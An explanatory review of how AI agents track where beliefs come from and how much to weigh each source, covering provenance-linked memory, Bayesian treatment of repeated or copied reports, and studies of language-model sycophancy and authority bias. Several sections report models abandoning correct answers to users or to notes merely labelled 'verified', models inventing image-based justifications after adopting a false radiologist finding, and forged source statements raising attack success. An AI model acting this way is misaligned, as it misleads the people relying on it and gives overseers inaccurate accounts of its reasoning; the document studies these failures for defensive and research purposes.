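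{E} ∪ {E} = {E}, and {E} ∪ {L} = {E, L}.

The program drops {E, L}, because E alone is enough, and leaves the payment with {E}. If E turns out to be false, the program can immediately discard every belief whose sets all contain E. An information-flow label of {ledger, email} on the amount would be less useful, because it doesn't show whether the belief needs both sources or either one is enough.

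### Dependency-tethered memory

Doyle's and de Kleer's programs need something to supply the justifications. In October 2026, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, presented Tether, a memory in which a language model extracts them from conversation. It deals with agents that check software and other items before publishing them. An item passes only if it has no fault of its own and everything it rests on also passes:

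pass(v) = own(v) ∧ pass(u₁) ∧ … ∧ pass(uₙ),

where u₁ to uₙ are the items that v rests on directly.

In one example, an agent checks a library in its first session and records that it passed. The library depends on another component, which depends on a signing key. In session 23, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. In session 29, the user asks the agent to publish the library, and the agent finds only the old record of a pass. That record was accurate when the agent wrote it, and the user didn't mention the library when reporting the revoked key.

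Tether adds a "derived_from" field to each record of a check, listing the exact versions the result depended on. The model fills in this field when it records the result, while the information is still in its context. Before a later session uses the memory, ordinary code follows these links through the entire store. If any linked item has failed or has a newer version, the software shows the agent "unsettled" instead of "passed", and the agent checks again.

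The researchers tested this on 720 requests to publish 2,903 items. The table shows how often the agent published an item that should have failed because of a fault in something it depended on:

| Memory | Faulty items published | Checks per request |
|---|---|---|
| None (check everything) | 0% | 4.05 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 2.54 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 3.35 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 3.45 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 2.01 |
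| Tether without the links | 61.9% | 1.08 |

Across all items, including those with faults of their own, Tether let the agent publish 0.5% that should have failed, making it nearly as safe as checking everything, with 37% fewer checks. A memory without the links still led to 25% of the faulty items being published, even when the models had the whole store as input. Showing the agent the records behind each result and letting it draw its own conclusions also worked less well, raising Tether's rate from 0.3% to 2.6%.

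Tether depends on recording links completely. When users explained the dependencies in a different session from the check, the rate rose to 9.4% or 22.1%, depending on which session came first. In those tests, the agent published 1 of the 370 faulty items whose links were complete and 40 of the 81 with a link missing. When a weaker model wrote the memory, the rate in the main setting was 30%.

None of these tests included an attacker. Tether's withdrawal step can only lower the agent's confidence in a result, so a forged report of a failure should cause extra checks rather than get a bad item approved. Unlike Doyle's program, the step also treats every support as necessary. If the invoice agent worked this way, it would have to recheck the £1,240 after the fraud was discovered, even though the ledger supports that figure.

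### Beliefs passed from one agent to another

Companies often divide work between agents, and a belief can lose its source when one agent passes it to another. Suppose one agent reads the mail and another makes payments. The mail agent sends the message "The supplier's account ends in 9082". The payment agent receives it as a tool result, in the same form as a ledger lookup, so its software could easily label the number "observed". If a coordinating agent writes the number into the payment agent's instructions, it may even arrive in the user role, with the user's authority.

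The sending agent therefore has to pass on the record, not just the sentence. *MemTX* (2026) describes a memory whose records could support this. Each record includes its source, how much authority that source has, an owner, the roles that may read or change it, and links to the records it came from. A shared copy has its own type, so software can distinguish it from an original belief. A record starts as raw and must become tentative, then validated, then committed before it counts as safe to act on. When an agent retracts a belief, the system repairs the records derived from it, so if the mail agent retracted the fraudulent number, the payment agent's record could be repaired too.

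It is much less clear how well labels survive such hand-offs in practice. Xu and colleagues note that their evaluation doesn't fully cover authority passed between agents. In their survey of agent provenance, Wang and colleagues list lineage across several agents as an open problem, and none of the 26 benchmarks and datasets they catalogue tests a complete chain of provenance.

Without that chain, two agents can also create the circular support that Doyle's program rules out. The mail agent tells the payment agent about 9082, the payment agent saves the number, and a month later the mail agent asks which account is on file. The answer looks like independent confirmation, but its only source is the original email.

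## How much a claim should count, given its source

An agent that has kept its source labels still has to decide how much to believe each source. When the employee contradicts the ledger about the due date, the agent should neither ignore the employee nor give in at once. Judging whether it deferred too much requires a standard for how much it should defer, and probability theory provides one.

### Weighing a single claim

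The standard is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. Being 90% sure of something is the same as giving it odds of 9 to 1. When a source makes a claim,

odds after = odds before × P(source says this if it is true) / P(source says this if it is false).

Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. It measures how much likelier the source is to make the claim when the claim is true.

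Suppose the invoice must be due on either 30 June or 31 July, and the ledger has left the agent 90% sure of June. The employee, who is right about such dates 80% of the time, says 31 July. The employee would say this 80% of the time if July were correct and 20% of the time if June were, so the odds on July rise fourfold and the odds on June fall to a quarter of what they were:

9 × 0.2/0.8 = 2.25, and 2.25 / (1 + 2.25) ≈ 69%.

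The agent should become noticeably less sure, perhaps check the original invoice, and still answer 30 June. It would be a mistake to switch to July, which assumes the employee is right more than 90% of the time, or to stay 90% sure, which gives the employee's word no weight.

*BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring sycophancy, also uses Bayes' rule as its standard. It separates changes in a model's beliefs that new information justifies from those that come from deferring to the user. Researchers can apply it without knowing the right answer.

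If a source would make a claim whether or not it was true, the claim has a likelihood ratio of one. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) point out in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that such evidence should have no impact. A thief would announce new bank details whether or not the supplier had changed banks, so an email that the agent knows came from a thief should not change its beliefs about the supplier's bank. If the agent isn't sure who wrote the email, it has to allow for the chance that the message is genuine, so the email counts for something, but much less than a confirmed notice would.

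### Hearing the same claim twice

Now suppose the employee says "No, it's definitely 31 July." If the agent treats this as a new piece of evidence, it multiplies the odds by a quarter again:

2.25 × 0.2/0.8 ≈ 0.56, or about 36%.

The agent now thinks July is more likely and changes its answer, although it has learned nothing new about the invoice. A third repetition would lower its confidence in June to 12%. With a source label, the agent can see that both statements came from the same person and keep its confidence in June at 69%.

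Repetition carries information if people insist more often when they are right. If this employee insists 90% of the time when right and 60% of the time when wrong, the second statement should lower the agent's confidence in its own answer from 69% to 60%, which is not enough to change that answer. If the employee has opened the original invoice in the meantime, the second statement rests on new evidence and deserves more weight. The agent therefore needs to know what the employee did between the two statements, as well as who made them.

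The same issue arises when a colleague agrees with the employee. If the colleague is also right 80% of the time and looked up the date independently, the agent's confidence should fall to 36% and it should change its answer. If the colleague only heard the date from the employee, the agent's confidence should stay at 69%. The two cases can look identical in the conversation, so the agent can tell them apart only if it knows where the colleague got the date.

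### Pooling reports that share a source

Engineers ran into this problem in networks of sensors that share estimates. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) explains that the members of a network become overconfident and wrong if they fail to account for information they have in common. Engineers call this "rumor propagation" or "data incest".

The mail agent and the payment agent could do the same. Suppose neither has seen the ledger, and both start with even odds on the two dates. The employee tells the mail agent 31 July, which raises its odds on July to 4 to 1. It passes this on to the payment agent, which adopts the same odds. If the mail agent later asks for the payment agent's opinion and multiplies the two together, it gets 16 to 1, or 94%, from one person's word. The correct calculation divides out what the two agents share:

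combined odds = (first agent's odds × second agent's odds) / odds from shared information = (4 × 4) / 4 = 4.

To do this division, an agent has to know what is shared, so it must keep the history of every piece of information it sends or receives. Sometimes it can't get the information it needs for an exact correction. *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013) describes a network in which members 3 and 4 have each used the estimates of members 1 and 2, and then report to member 5. Member 5 can add the two reports and subtract the estimates that it would otherwise count twice, but it can't subtract member 2's estimate if it has no direct link to that member. *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) finds the same problem in online reputation systems, where earlier reviews influence reviewers, and notes a similar one in an algorithm for computer vision and error-correcting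 codes.

Reports from a common source aren't always exact copies. Two clerks might read the same blurred invoice and make partly different mistakes. If k reports have errors that follow a normal distribution, with equal variance and a correlation of ρ, together they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent reports. With ρ = 0 they are worth k, and with ρ = 1 they are worth one. With ρ = 0.3, even an unlimited number of reports is worth only about 3.3.

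Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, worked out the equivalent for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. The last column of this table converts their weights into the confidence an agent should have after three agreeing reports from one source, if it started at 50%:

| Correlation between the reports | Worth in independent reports | Confidence |
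|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% |

The rule "count each source once" is therefore right for exact copies and too strict for everything else. Shao and colleagues tested it on models that had been told exactly how the reports depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost perfectly without the rule. When they were instructed to count each source once, both models did so in all 744 cases where the reports shared a source but had independent errors, which made their answers wrong by about 21 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted exact copies, giving three of them the weight of 2.9 independent reports, and the instruction helped in those cases.

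When an agent doesn't know how correlated its reports are, it can use covariance intersection, a cautious method that engineers often use for this problem. The method avoids overconfidence whatever the correlation is, but wastes some information when the reports are independent. That seems sensible for payments, where overconfidence would do more harm than an extra phone call to check.

### Finding copies without labels

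Often nobody has recorded who copied whom. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined 200,000 English news articles and found that at least 18.9% were near-copies of an article from another outlet. They then asked language models whether false claims about invented people were true. The small open model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reprints. A note saying that the reprints were all one wire story made little difference to phi4, but it cut the acceptance rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 76% to zero.

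If a model ignores such notes, removing the copies before it sees them works better. Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into a stream of real articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of detected copies. Its acceptance of copied claims fell from about 60% to 9%. It still accepted 34% when the attacker reworded the reports and added invented details. The method also doesn't protect against outlets that agree on a lie without copying each other.

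Shared mistakes can also reveal copying. *Data Fusion* (2015) explains that when two websites share many false values, one has probably copied the other, because independent mistakes would usually differ. Shared correct values are weaker evidence of copying, since two accurate sites will agree on many facts anyway. If two supplier directories list the same wrong postcode, an agent should be slow to count them as two sources for an account number. It shouldn't discard the copier altogether, since a copier may have checked some entries or added its own. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) reports that discounting copied values can correct half of the errors made by taking the most common answer.

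### Trusting someone without a track record

An agent often has to weigh a claim from a speaker it knows nothing about. Philosophers have long argued over whether a hearer in that position needs independent reasons to trust the speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls those who think so reductionists. Their view goes back to David Hume, and it requires reasons that don't rest on what other people have said. They argue that without this requirement, a hearer could justifiably believe any anonymous blogger. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, think that people may believe what they're told unless they have a reason to doubt it. They argue that if hearers needed independent reasons, a traveller in a foreign city couldn't justifiably accept a stranger's directions to a hotel, and young children couldn't learn from their parents.

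Roughly, in terms of odds, a non-reductionist gives an unknown speaker's claim a likelihood ratio above one by default, while a reductionist waits for evidence. This difference matters less once the hearer knows something about the speaker. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines a listener sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. It seems reasonable to believe the descriptions until the listener opens their eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. Goldman adds that default trust doesn't help when two speakers contradict each other, because the hearer can't believe both. The invoice agent has two conflicting sources, so it needs to find out which was better placed to know the date.

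Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people trust what others tell them while also checking it. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide but unconsciously monitor everyone's path and pay closer attention when someone behaves oddly. In conversation, listeners check whether the source is competent and honest, and whether the claim fits what they already believe.

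*Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber, 2013) argues that people tell the truth in large part because listeners check what they are told. That makes default trust riskier for an agent than for a person. A stranger who gives false directions may have to face the traveller again, but someone who emails a thousand accounting agents loses little if 999 of them ignore the message. An agent that believes by default also gives people more reason to lie to it. Trusting the employee by default is easier to defend, because the company has identified them and can hold them responsible.

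### What users know best

For some claims, the user is the best source available. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Gil, who looks to be in his early twenties but says he is 29. The hearer should accept the correction, because Gil knows his own age. If Lucy instead says Gil must be in his early thirties, it is much less clear whether the hearer should believe her or keep their first impression.

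The invoice agent should also accept the employee's word on what they want done, when they will be on leave, or what they promised the supplier on the phone. The employee would rarely say such things if they were false, so the likelihood ratio is very high, and the agent usually has no better source. Treating statements like "I want this paid early" as suspiciously as a disputed date would make the agent useless without making it more accurate.

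A source's honesty matters even when its competence isn't in doubt. People know their own job titles, but an impostor has a good reason to type "I'm the finance director". When a user's claim about themselves would lead the agent to make a payment or reveal a secret, the agent should check it against the company's records.

### Objections

The agent can manage with rough estimates of reliability. Nobody knows that the employee is right 80% of the time, and reliability also varies by topic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people's friends are usually reliable about what music they like, but often less so about politics. If the agent starts out 90% confident in its answer of 30 June, it should keep that answer after one contradiction whether the employee is right 55% of the time or 85%. It doesn't need a number to see that an empty repetition adds nothing.

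An agent could learn how reliable people are by trusting them less whenever they contradict what it believes, but this can entrench its errors. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the employee always gets dates right and a 40% chance that they guess at random and are right half the time. After the employee contradicts the ledger by saying 31 July, Bayes' rule cuts the 60% to 23%. The agent's estimate of the chance that the employee will get the next date right falls from 80% to 62%. If the ledger was wrong, the agent now trusts the employee less because they tried to correct it.

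Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, simulated agents that learn in this way from ten reports by a single source. Unless the agents already had a good idea of how often such claims were true, they were hardly more accurate than an agent that never changed its level of trust, and they failed to notice when a source was consistently wrong. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, show that the beliefs of agents who follow Bayes' rule can move further apart on the same evidence, just because the agents began with different opinions of the sources.

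A better method is to adjust trust in a source only after its claim has been checked against something decisive, such as the original invoice or a call to the supplier. People can learn how reliable pregnancy tests are in this way, because every result eventually proves right or wrong. The method requires source labels, because an agent that has forgotten who said 31 July can't trust that source more when the invoice confirms the date. However, few disputed claims can be settled this clearly, and Merdes and colleagues consider the general problem unsolved.

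Another objection is that an argument should be judged on its content, whoever makes it. The philosopher Paul Grice noted that a proof should persuade the listener through its premises, not through trust in the speaker. Suppose the employee says "The invoice is dated 1 June and we have 60 days to pay, so it's due on 31 July." The agent can check the counting itself, so the employee's reliability doesn't matter there. But the invoice date and the payment terms are factual claims, and the agent has to look them up or take the employee's word for them.

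The source also limits how much reported evidence can count. If the employee reports correctly 80% of the time, even a description of decisive evidence, such as a signed contract, can't have a likelihood ratio above 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the employee produces the contract, that limit no longer applies, because the agent can read it directly. Hahn and colleagues found in two experiments that people combine content and source roughly as Bayes' rule predicts, and that each affects how much the other matters.

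Discounting a claim because of its source can also be unfair. What philosophers call "epistemic injustice" includes giving speakers less credit than they deserve, for instance out of prejudice. When the speaker is more reliable than the hearer assumes, this is also an error under Bayes' rule, as much as believing them too readily would be. A source label should therefore record how a claim arrived and what the speaker was in a position to know, and leave out traits such as accent or nationality. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a statistic about a group can be accurate and still be an unfair reason to doubt one of its members.

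## How models respond when only the source of a claim changes

Researchers can measure how much weight a language model gives each source by keeping a false claim the same, changing who makes it, and counting how often the model gives up a correct answer. Most models respond to the source, and they usually give experts more weight than strangers. But they often defer much more than the evidence justifies, and a source that merely sounds official can sway them the most.

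### The same wrong answer from different people

Shapira and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly and added a sentence supporting a wrong answer. To make this answer tempting, they chose the wrong option that another model, Llama 3.3, rated most likely.

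In the simplest version, the user writes "I believe the answer is C." In other versions, the same answer comes from a friend, a professor who teaches the subject, a standard textbook, or two independent experts. In the last version, the model has to call a lookup tool, which returns C. Models followed the user more often than the friend, but far less often than the credible sources. They followed the lookup tool especially often.

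The models were influenced more by how the answer was described than by how it reached them. Most models followed the claim nearly as often when the user only reported that the tool had returned C as when they had called the tool themselves. An employee who tells the invoice agent "the ledger says 31 July" might therefore be almost as persuasive as the ledger. The agent's software can tell these cases apart by checking whether anyone queried the ledger.

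The researchers also gave an anonymous source a track record, describing it as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Models followed it more often as the figure rose, as they should. Some of these switches were reasonable. MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options, so if a source is right 90% of the time and its mistakes fall evenly on the other nine, hearing its answer should multiply the odds of that answer over the model's own by 0.9/(0.1/9) = 81. A model that believed the stated figure and had narrowed the question to those two answers should switch unless it was about 99% sure of its own. For a source that is right 20% of the time, the multiplier is only 2.25.

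Next, the researchers had the user and another source support different wrong answers in the same prompt. When models abandoned their own answer, they mostly sided with whichever source seemed more trustworthy, often by a large margin. Models don't automatically side with the user.

To test whether models agree with users just to please them, Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both cases, the models' score depended only on being correct, and the user's false claim had about the same effect. The researchers confirmed that the models had understood this setup, partly by giving them a side task in which the best choice depended on who would see the answer.

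So the models agreed even when the user wasn't watching. Training on human approval could still explain this, since a model that raters rewarded for agreeing might keep doing so in private.

### Weight and firmness

Counting how often a model changes its answer mixes up the weight it gives a claim and how sure it was beforehand. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated the two. They define the gap as the model's lead for its own answer over the suggested one:

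gap = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer).

The push is how much the claim reduces the gap. It equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that the model implicitly assigns to the claim, which is the quantity that should depend on the source under Bayes' rule. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a claim lowers two models' log-odds on their own answers by 3, which divides the odds by about 20. The first model started with log-odds of 2, or odds of about 7 to 1, and it switches. The second started with log-odds of 5, or odds of about 148 to 1, and still favours its own answer by about 7 to 1. Both models gave the claim the same weight, and the second looks more resistant only because it started out more confident.

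Yao and colleagues measured how answers change with the source of a claim in 13 versions of open models from five families, at different stages of training. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, ranked sources in the same order as the finished models, with a professor above someone unreliable. Later training changed how much weight the models gave each source and made them surer of their answers. A finished model can therefore change its answer less often than its base model without being any better at judging claims.

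In conversation, base models mostly kept their answers when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every model with further training changed its answer more often than its base. When the user also named an alternative, most of the trained models abandoned high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones, which Yao and colleagues call compliance. A model weighing evidence would keep its high-confidence answers more often. A source label seems unlikely to fix this, because the conversation already shows that the objection comes from the user.

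### The price of resisting users

A model can also resist users' suggestions because it resists suggestions from any source. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted an answer when it came from a user and when the prompt credited it to something more reliable, for example a textbook, a tool or an expert. In half of these questions, the model's initial answer was wrong and the suggested answer was right.

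| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 does much better than Sonnet 5 on a test that counts only deference to users, but it also rejects many correct suggestions. Half of the credible source's suggestions were correct, so even if Opus 5 rejected every wrong one, it accepted at most about 54% of the correct ones. Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones. An invoice agent like Opus 5 would probably trust the ledger when the employee misremembers a date, but it might also stick with 4417 after a colleague has confirmed that the supplier changed banks.

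Firmness could explain this difference between models, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore also compared each model with itself, before and after attempts to make it less sycophantic. One was a system prompt telling it to avoid being overly agreeable and to check the user's claims. Another, which they could try only on open models, adjusted the model's activations. These methods targeted deference to users, but the more they reduced it, the more they also tended to reduce deference to credible sources. The correlation between the two drops was 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones.

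The prompts could also do other damage. On one set of questions, the gentler prompt cut the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gave in to users from 57.4% to 21.8%, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 57.0% to 35.9%. The same prompt hardly changed how often Qwen2.5 7B gave in.

### Removing a thousand weights

The trade-off might exist because the same parts of a model handle both behaviours. To find out, Shapira and colleagues looked for the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, that support sycophancy in those two open models. They collected 512 examples in which each model had given in to a user. For each weight w, they estimated how much less likely those replies would become if w were zero:

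effect of removing w ≈ −w · ∂ℓ/∂w,

where ℓ is the negative logarithm of the reply's probability. A large positive average means that the weight helps to produce sycophantic replies. The researchers made the same estimate for 512 ordinary questions and instructions, and left alone the weights that mattered most there. They then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, about one in every ten million that were eligible.

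Removing the chosen weights cut the rate at which Llama gave in to users from 57.4% to 37.5% on new questions, while removing 1,000 random weights of similar size made no difference. The effect carried over to other wordings and to a set of questions that the researchers hadn't used to choose the weights. The model's general abilities stayed close to their original level.

The models also became harder to correct, even though none of the examples used to choose the weights involved an outside source. This table shows how far a claim moved each model towards the suggested answer, in log-odds:

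| Claim | Llama 3.1, before → after | Qwen2.5, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer from the user | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Wrong answer from a reliable source | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| Right answer from a reliable source | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

The operation was meant to reduce the effect of users' wrong answers. In Llama, it cut that effect by 35%, but it also cut the effect of right answers from reliable sources, which is worth keeping, by 53%. It worked better in Qwen, where the drops were 42% and 25%.

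Finally, the researchers chose a new set of 1,000 weights using claims from reliable sources and no user opinions. In Llama, 39% of these weights were also in the sycophancy set, and in Qwen 30%. Choosing the sycophancy set again from fresh examples gave an overlap of 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen, while a set chosen for recalling facts overlapped by about 1%. Deferring to users and learning from sources therefore seem to rely partly on the same weights.

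### A note from a "verified source"

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, put more emphasis on the difference. They asked eight models trivia questions with two possible answers, such as how many chains are in a furlong (ten). They then added a note that began "According to the verified source" and gave the answer as eight.

The note changed 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of the eight models. It changed only 0.6% in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the scoring software could read only 77% of that model's replies. In all five open models, a note that "one source suggests" the wrong answer caused the fewest errors, and a note citing a "verified source" caused the most. Google's open model Gemma 4 gave about 13% wrong answers with the first note and about 67% with the second.

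Nobody had verified anything, and anyone can type the word "verified", so the models can't be defended on the grounds that people should defer to a verified source. Some of the facts weren't obscure, either. Qwen3.5 correctly said that the third colour of the Hungarian flag is green, then changed its answer to blue after reading the note.

For comparison, Kumar and Chopra had the user say "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure" before giving the same wrong answer. These are the changes in the share of wrong answers, in percentage points, for five of the models:

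| Model | Verified source | User claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma 4 | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

The gap between source and user was smaller in the other three models, Qwen3.5 and two versions of OLMo. The two sentences also differ in how confident they sound and where they appear in the prompt, so the source may not explain the whole difference.

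Even so, judging Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 by their resistance to users would be seriously misleading. Both would pass a sycophancy test and then accept the same falsehood from a note described in its own text as verified. They also show that resistance to users and resistance to sources don't have to rise together, although they did in Shapira and colleagues' comparison.

A false claim also seems to have less influence, though still a lot, when the note is in a block marked as a retrieved document rather than in the ordinary prompt. In a separate test, Qwen3.5 gave the wrong answer 85% of the time when the note was in the ordinary prompt and 41% of the time when it was in a document block. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 98% and 70%.

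### Can both findings hold?

Kumar and Chopra went on to change the models' activations. They averaged the change in activations that the source's claim caused, which gave them a "source direction", and found a "user direction" in the same way. If h is the model's activations and v is one of these directions, with length one, they removed it by computing

h′ = h − (h · v)v.

The table shows how removing each direction changed the rate of following wrong answers, in percentage points:

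| Model | Direction removed | Following the source | Following the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS show a fairly clear separation between the source and user directions. OLMo-3.1 doesn't, since removing its source direction reduced deference to users slightly more than removing its user direction did. In OLMo-2, removing an unrelated direction had just as large an effect, so Kumar and Chopra drew no conclusion from that model.

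The source and user directions are also nearly the same, with a cosine similarity between 0.90 and 0.99 (identical directions score 1). In GPT-OSS, removing the user direction also removed about nine-tenths of the source direction's length, yet the model still followed the source almost as often. Either the small remainder matters a great deal, or these averages miss much of what determines the model's response.

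A second experiment gives better evidence. Kumar and Chopra took the difference between the source's effect and the user's and removed what the two had in common. Adding the result to the model's activations made it treat a source's claim more like a user's, or the reverse, without changing the prompt. In three models, shifting the source towards the user closed 55–61% of the gap between them. They fixed the settings before testing on 512 new questions, but in the removal experiment they had picked the layers that gave the largest effects.

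Both studies can be right, because a model may represent the fact that somebody endorsed an answer separately from who that person was. Removing weights that support the first representation would make the model less responsive to everyone, as Shapira and colleagues found, while changing the second would affect its response to some kinds of speaker more than others. An overlap of about a third between the two sets of weights fits this explanation well. So does Kumar and Chopra's further finding that adding a direction learned from verified sources made GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 give in more often to a persistent user.

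Kumar and Chopra offer this account as an interpretation, because they didn't isolate the shared part. The two studies also used different models and methods, so the best test would be to run both on the same model.

Separating users from sources wouldn't remove the trade-off, because a source can make both bad claims that the model should reject and good ones that it should accept. Kumar and Chopra reduced Qwen3.5's errors on wrong-source prompts from 42.7% to 5.2% by removing a related direction, but they didn't test whether the model still learned from correct sources. They built that direction from both correct and incorrect endorsements, so removing it might well make the model ignore both.

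### A tool and a radiologist

A model might judge sources better when it can examine the evidence for itself. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, tried this with four Anthropic models and 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. The model first answered from the image alone. It then received a false finding, either from an image-analysis tool that it could call or as a sentence attributed to a radiologist, and answered again. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer:

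| Model | Correct at first | Gave way to the tool | Gave way to the "radiologist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 43% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 8% | 77% |

Opus 5 gave in to the tool in one of 13 cases and to the radiologist in ten. The more advanced models discounted the tool much more than Haiku did, but they gave in to the sentence attributed to the radiologist almost as often.

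Discounting the tool wasn't necessarily good judgement. Opus 5 seems to have mostly ignored the tool, since it gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong. It had answered five of those 18 questions incorrectly by itself, so a correct tool could have helped. Haiku, which trusted the tool most, was the most accurate of the four models without help.

The experiment can't show that the word "radiologist" made the difference. The tool's finding arrived as structured data that the model had requested, while the radiologist's arrived as prose in the user's message. Models that gave way to the radiologist's finding might therefore just have been deferring to the user. In some cases, models also never saw the tool's false finding because they didn't call the tool. Sonnet 5 called it in only 8 of its 15 cases, and it gave way in 37.5% of those 8, compared with 20% of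 all 15. Roy and colleagues point out that two more conditions would separate the explanations, one with a machine's finding in the user's message and one with a radiologist's opinion that the agent retrieves with a tool.

The samples are also very small. The researchers planned to use 251 questions but stopped at 20. Opus 5 gave way in 7 to 10 of 13 cases, depending on how they worded the sentence about the radiologist. An instruction to check automated findings against the image seemed to help the other three models resist the tool, but there was too little evidence to be sure.

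The models' explanations may be the most worrying result. In one case, Opus 5 first described the patient's diaphragm as having its normal dome shape. After reading the radiologist's supposed finding, it said the same image showed that the dome had been lost, and that this agreed with the radiologist. Models that adopted the supposed finding almost never mentioned that it conflicted with their first answer, and they usually cited the image as their reason. Someone checking why the invoice agent changed a due date might likewise find that it confidently cites the ledger.

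### Keeping new evidence out of the measurement

People who contradict a model sometimes know something it doesn't, so a fair test of sycophancy has to exclude these cases. To do this, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, choose claims about the world on which an ordinary user is unlikely to have information that the model lacks, such as the effect of social media on teenagers' mental health. They have two models write the prompts and instruct them not to give any evidence. The same models then check each prompt, and the researchers discard it if either finds substantial new evidence.

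Each of the 349 claims has up to 32 prompts, from users who range from sceptical to convinced. Language models read each prompt and each reply, and estimate how likely the writer seems to think the claim is. For each claim, the researchers fit the line

logit(c) = α + β · logit(v),

where v is the probability the user seems to give the claim, c is the probability the reply expresses, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). The Pander Score is the average slope β, multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means that the user's opinion makes no difference.

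In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1 in conversation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 28. Suppose GLM-5.2 would express 50% confidence in a claim to a neutral user. With a score of 28, it would express about 60% to a user who was 80% sure the claim was true, and about 40% to one who was 80% sure it was false.

All 18 models scored higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted. The researchers counted only tasks where the truth clearly mattered, such as writing a report in favour of discharging a patient whose symptoms a doctor has misread. Fable 5 rose to 19, GPT-5.6 Sol to 18 and GLM-5.2 to 70. These scores are more relevant to the invoice example because agents mostly receive instructions. The agent may correct an employee who asks whether the invoice is due on 31 July, but accept the date from one who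 says "Schedule this for the due date, 31 July."

However, a score of 0 would be the wrong target for the invoice agent. The employee may have spoken to the supplier, so their opinion about the date is evidence even when they don't explain it. Botas and colleagues also warn that a rigid model could score well while ignoring new information. Their score needs a companion test that checks whether the model changes its mind when the user or another source offers good evidence.

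### Source labels that the model can check

In most of these experiments, the model could read who had supposedly made the claim. It erred by giving that source the wrong weight, and better tracking of sources wouldn't fix that.

A source label can increase errors if it sounds more authoritative than the source deserves. If a developer's software marks every search result "verified", the model could accept an answer that it would otherwise have questioned. A label such as "read (email from an unconfirmed sender)" is safer because it describes how the text arrived without implying that the text is reliable.

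A document's text shouldn't be able to determine its source label. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) tested messages that came with a written statement of their source. When attackers forged this statement, one Claude model's failure rate rose from 13% to 52%, even though its system prompt described incoming content as untrusted. The paper didn't test signed messages, whose source the receiver can verify, and it warns against applying the result to them.

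No published experiment seems to compare verified source labels with merely asserted ones while keeping the factual claim the same, and none seems to require a model to name the source of each premise before it answers a disputed question. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) includes an instruction to be sceptical of information that comes directly from the user, but this is a general warning about one source and doesn't make the model identify where a particular claim came from.

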